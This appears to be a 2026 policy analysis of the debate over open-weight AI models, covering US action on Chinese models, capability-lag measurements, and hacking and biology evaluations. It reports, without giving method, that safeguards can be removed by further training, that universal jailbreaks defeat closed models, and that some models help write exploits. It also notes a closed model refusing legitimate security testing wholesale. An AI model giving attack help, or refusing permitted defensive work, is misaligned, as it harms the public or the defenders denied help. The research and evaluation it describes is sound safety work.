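In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that a ban on open models "may seem hard to imagine". Three months later, American officials were discussing how to keep American companies from using Chinese open models.

The Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The list restricts American companies' dealings with the foreign organisations on it. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

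Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling it from Anthropic's models, which means training it on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese labs. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials were also considering milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings.

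Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban on Chinese AI models would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights. The Entity List alone would not stop people from downloading them either. The Chinese company Zhipu was already on the list when it released its newest model in 2026, and the weights are still public.

Andreessen Horowitz and 24 other companies and organisations responded with Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault had called many of the marginal risks speculative, so this was a noticeable concession, although a letter with 25 signatories may not reflect the firm's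 preferred wording. The signatories still opposed a ban, arguing in part that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

They also defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They distinguished it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they said called for targeted legal and commercial measures. The distinction matters in practice to American developers of open models. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from a Chinese open model to train Inkling, and a broad rule against distillation could cover that kind of work. But the signatories don't say what makes extraction unlawful. Using fake accounts to collect a rival's outputs is an easy case, but a paying customer who breaks the terms of service is harder to classify.

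The letter doesn't mention China. Its signatories defend open weights in general, and Ramaswamy and Perault treat China's success as a reason to help American open developers. They don't say whether their opposition to bans extends to bans on Chinese models. This omission matters because anyone who accepts the firm's warnings about Chinese values and dependence has a reason to restrict Chinese models as well as to fund American ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

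### The House chairmen's report and the outcome so far

Congress took up both halves of the argument. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published their joint report after a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

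The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because people can modify and rename them and build them into other products. The comparison has limits, since a company can sometimes switch models by editing a few lines of code, but the chairmen say replacing a modified model can take months.

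They also write that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This safety problem would exist whichever country a model came from.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also urged President Donald Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Ramaswamy and Perault had asked for much the same help in April, but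 the chairmen added the restrictions on Chinese models.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the distillation allegations by mid-October. In November it was considering requiring American companies to disclose when they use Chinese models, which would discourage their use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

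## What do safety critics answer on misuse and proliferation?

AI safety researchers have for years given warnings about open models in general that are similar to the House chairmen's warning about Zhipu's newest model. They argue, as NTIA described, that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and that the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. They add that open models match the abilities of closed ones after a short lag. They therefore expect that once a closed model can help with a serious attack, an open model with the same ability and removable safeguards will follow within months.

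Andreessen Horowitz hardly disputes how open models can spread and be misused, so the disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the models' abilities are and whether openness helps defenders enough to outweigh that danger.

### What the critics propose

Critics agree more on the problem than on the remedy. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took a strict position in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). It wanted better forecasts of when highly capable AI would arrive, and it wanted the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

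Withers (2024), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that open weights help researchers and customers. But he objected that safety training mostly leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place, which is why people can reverse it so easily. Further training can also add abilities. For example, a government could use its own private hacking data to make a downloaded model more dangerous than the original. Withers suggested that, as long as America kept its overall lead in AI models, it might encourage the spread of models about as good as China's or slightly better, and discourage the spread of its most advanced ones. America still had that lead in mid-2026, although the most capable open models by then were Chinese.

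Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026, while officials were discussing a ban on Chinese models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's, which could happen whether or not the weights were public. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

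Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If the developer couldn't publish it, his proposal would resemble SB 1047's duty to withhold an unreasonably dangerous model, and would be harder on open models for the same reason. He admits that the tests would need to be global, with China taking part.

Anthropic would gain from rules that slow its open competitors. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, charges that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit that sells no competing model, goes further than Amodei. Its head, Henry Papadatos, wants the industry to stop open-sourcing dangerous capabilities altogether, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

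### How much time do closed models' safeguards buy?

The research group Epoch AI measured open models' capability lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't release all their best models.

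Mozilla got a similar answer from data on the length of tasks models can handle. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models trail by 4.4 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched Zhipu's June 2026 model with a closed model from the previous December. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Epoch AI made its own estimate for hacking in October and lists it in *Open-weight models*.

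| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Withers expected rising costs and growing secrecy to widen the gap. It hasn't widened much. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months for 2023 to October 2025.

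On these figures, even if a closed lab's safeguards perfectly prevent its model from helping with a serious attack, anyone can download a model that offers similar help four to seven months later. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026. GLM-5.2, which AISI found comparable on short hacking tasks, came out 131 days later, on 16 June.

People get around the safeguards on closed models, which makes them somewhat less effective in practice. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are wordings that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. A closed lab can at least fix jailbreaks once it learns of them, and it can gain time by keeping a model private for longer.

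### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is the most concrete. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged step 17 a month later, and the best American closed models averaged step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

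In tests before Moonshot released its weights, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 was also much worse than the best models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

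Misusing such models may not even require removing safeguards. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. In CAISI's tests, it refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that simply involved developing an exploit. An attacker who leaves out the motive would therefore get help from the model as published.

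Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports findings by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that state-linked Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI for routine work and to write malicious software. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, though DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and nobody knows how much these groups would have managed with closed models. But the findings do show that open models can be useful to experienced attackers without being the best available.

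### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

In their July letter, Andreessen Horowitz and the other signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' in order to detect and simulate attacks. NTIA had made a similar point in 2024.

There is some evidence that open models help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its benchmark, and a security team with a legitimate task could run into the same refusals. Open models can also be cheaper to run. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable.

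Those prices are just as attractive to attackers, who can also move faster than defenders. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. In Epoch AI's October work, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In this case, the open-source practice of publishing fixes gave the attacker instructions for exploiting browsers that hadn't yet been updated.

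The firm's argument works best for organisations that can act quickly on what a model finds, but that doesn't mean defenders gain more overall. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. AISI treats the capability lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models before everyone else gets similar tools. That is a good reason for defenders to have strong models early, but a weaker one for giving the same models to everyone at once.

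### Biological weapons

In 2024 NTIA found that no model gave would-be weapon makers more help than the internet did, but it warned that better multi-step reasoning or training on specialised data could change this. By 2025 the closed labs were less confident. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues recount in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

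SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The models beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Their results on longer tasks, which they carried out themselves, were strong but less conclusive.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for new types. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are a company's cautious judgments about its own closed models, and nobody has measured them against real attacks. Still, they make it hard to rely on NTIA's 2024 finding today.

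A large experiment is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Those who had help from AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of biology tasks. Models that do well on written questions evidently don't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. However, a trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, and it didn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain. The models dated from mid-2025, so they were older than GPT-5.5 and much older than the ones Anthropic assessed this autumn.

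If biology follows the general lag, an open model could match Claude Opus 5.5 in early 2027. SaferAI has already found that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. A delay that short would do little to help defenders against a biological attack. A software company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but Amodei notes that defending against a new pandemic virus takes years even in the best case. The critics' best evidence is on hacking, where defenders can respond fastest. They have much less evidence on biology, even though a mistake there would be the hardest to correct.

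### Does marginal risk answer the critics?

Ramaswamy and Perault want governments to ask how much an open release adds to existing risk. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the researchers played a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

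The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Afterward it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, which supports the critics' point about removing safeguards. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology and another at hacking.

The biology version improved a lot. It narrowly beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lost on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version hardly improved, and it failed every attack on OpenAI's simulated networks unless it got hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to give novices meaningful help with known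 biological threats.

This study is a serious attempt to apply the test that Ramaswamy and Perault recommend, and it supported release. If anything, it overstates what gpt-oss added in biology, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same training. But they were judging their own company's product, mostly with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. More training data or better tools might also have brought out more ability from the model.

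Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Something like this seems to be happening with hacking. In August 2025 gpt-oss couldn't complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks unaided, and within a year Kimi K3 had completed one on AISI's. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough.

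The marginal-risk argument is still a fair answer to anyone who wants to restrict a model no better than those already available, but it doesn't address critics' calls to limit how capable open models can become.

### Does outside scrutiny make open models safer?

The July letter compares open models with open-source software, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Withers argued that researchers also can't isolate a fault in the weights, and that a weakness is often hard to fix reliably even when they understand it.

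A more basic difference is that people who run ordinary software usually want its security holes closed, so they install the repair, while someone who misuses a model benefits from the weakness and will keep the old copy. NTIA made the related point that a vulnerability the person running the model doesn't want is easier to prevent than a harm that person intends.

Scrutiny does help people find out what a model can do. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing Zhipu's cooperation. To test closed models, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public doesn't get. AISI also says some safety research requires access to the weights. Independent researchers can therefore check an open model without the developer's consent, which is an advantage over closed models. But they do so after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the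 model, though the findings can help improve the next one.

### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

One promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data of several small, 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their strict filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version, in which a second AI model checked the flagged documents, added less than 1% to the computing needed.

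The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while people can typically undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried stopped an attack that combined extra training with supplied information. It is also unclear how well the method works for much larger models, which may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

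Removing only some of the biology data from training seems to do little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found the model no weaker at biology than they would have expected without the cuts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead explores training a model in parts so that the developer can control who gets its dual-use abilities. Amodei mentions similar research by Anthropic and AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer.

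Moonshot has now tried filtering on a leading model, removing hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still beat its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond the best that exists anywhere. That would still allow it to release weights that match the closed models' hacking ability a few months later.
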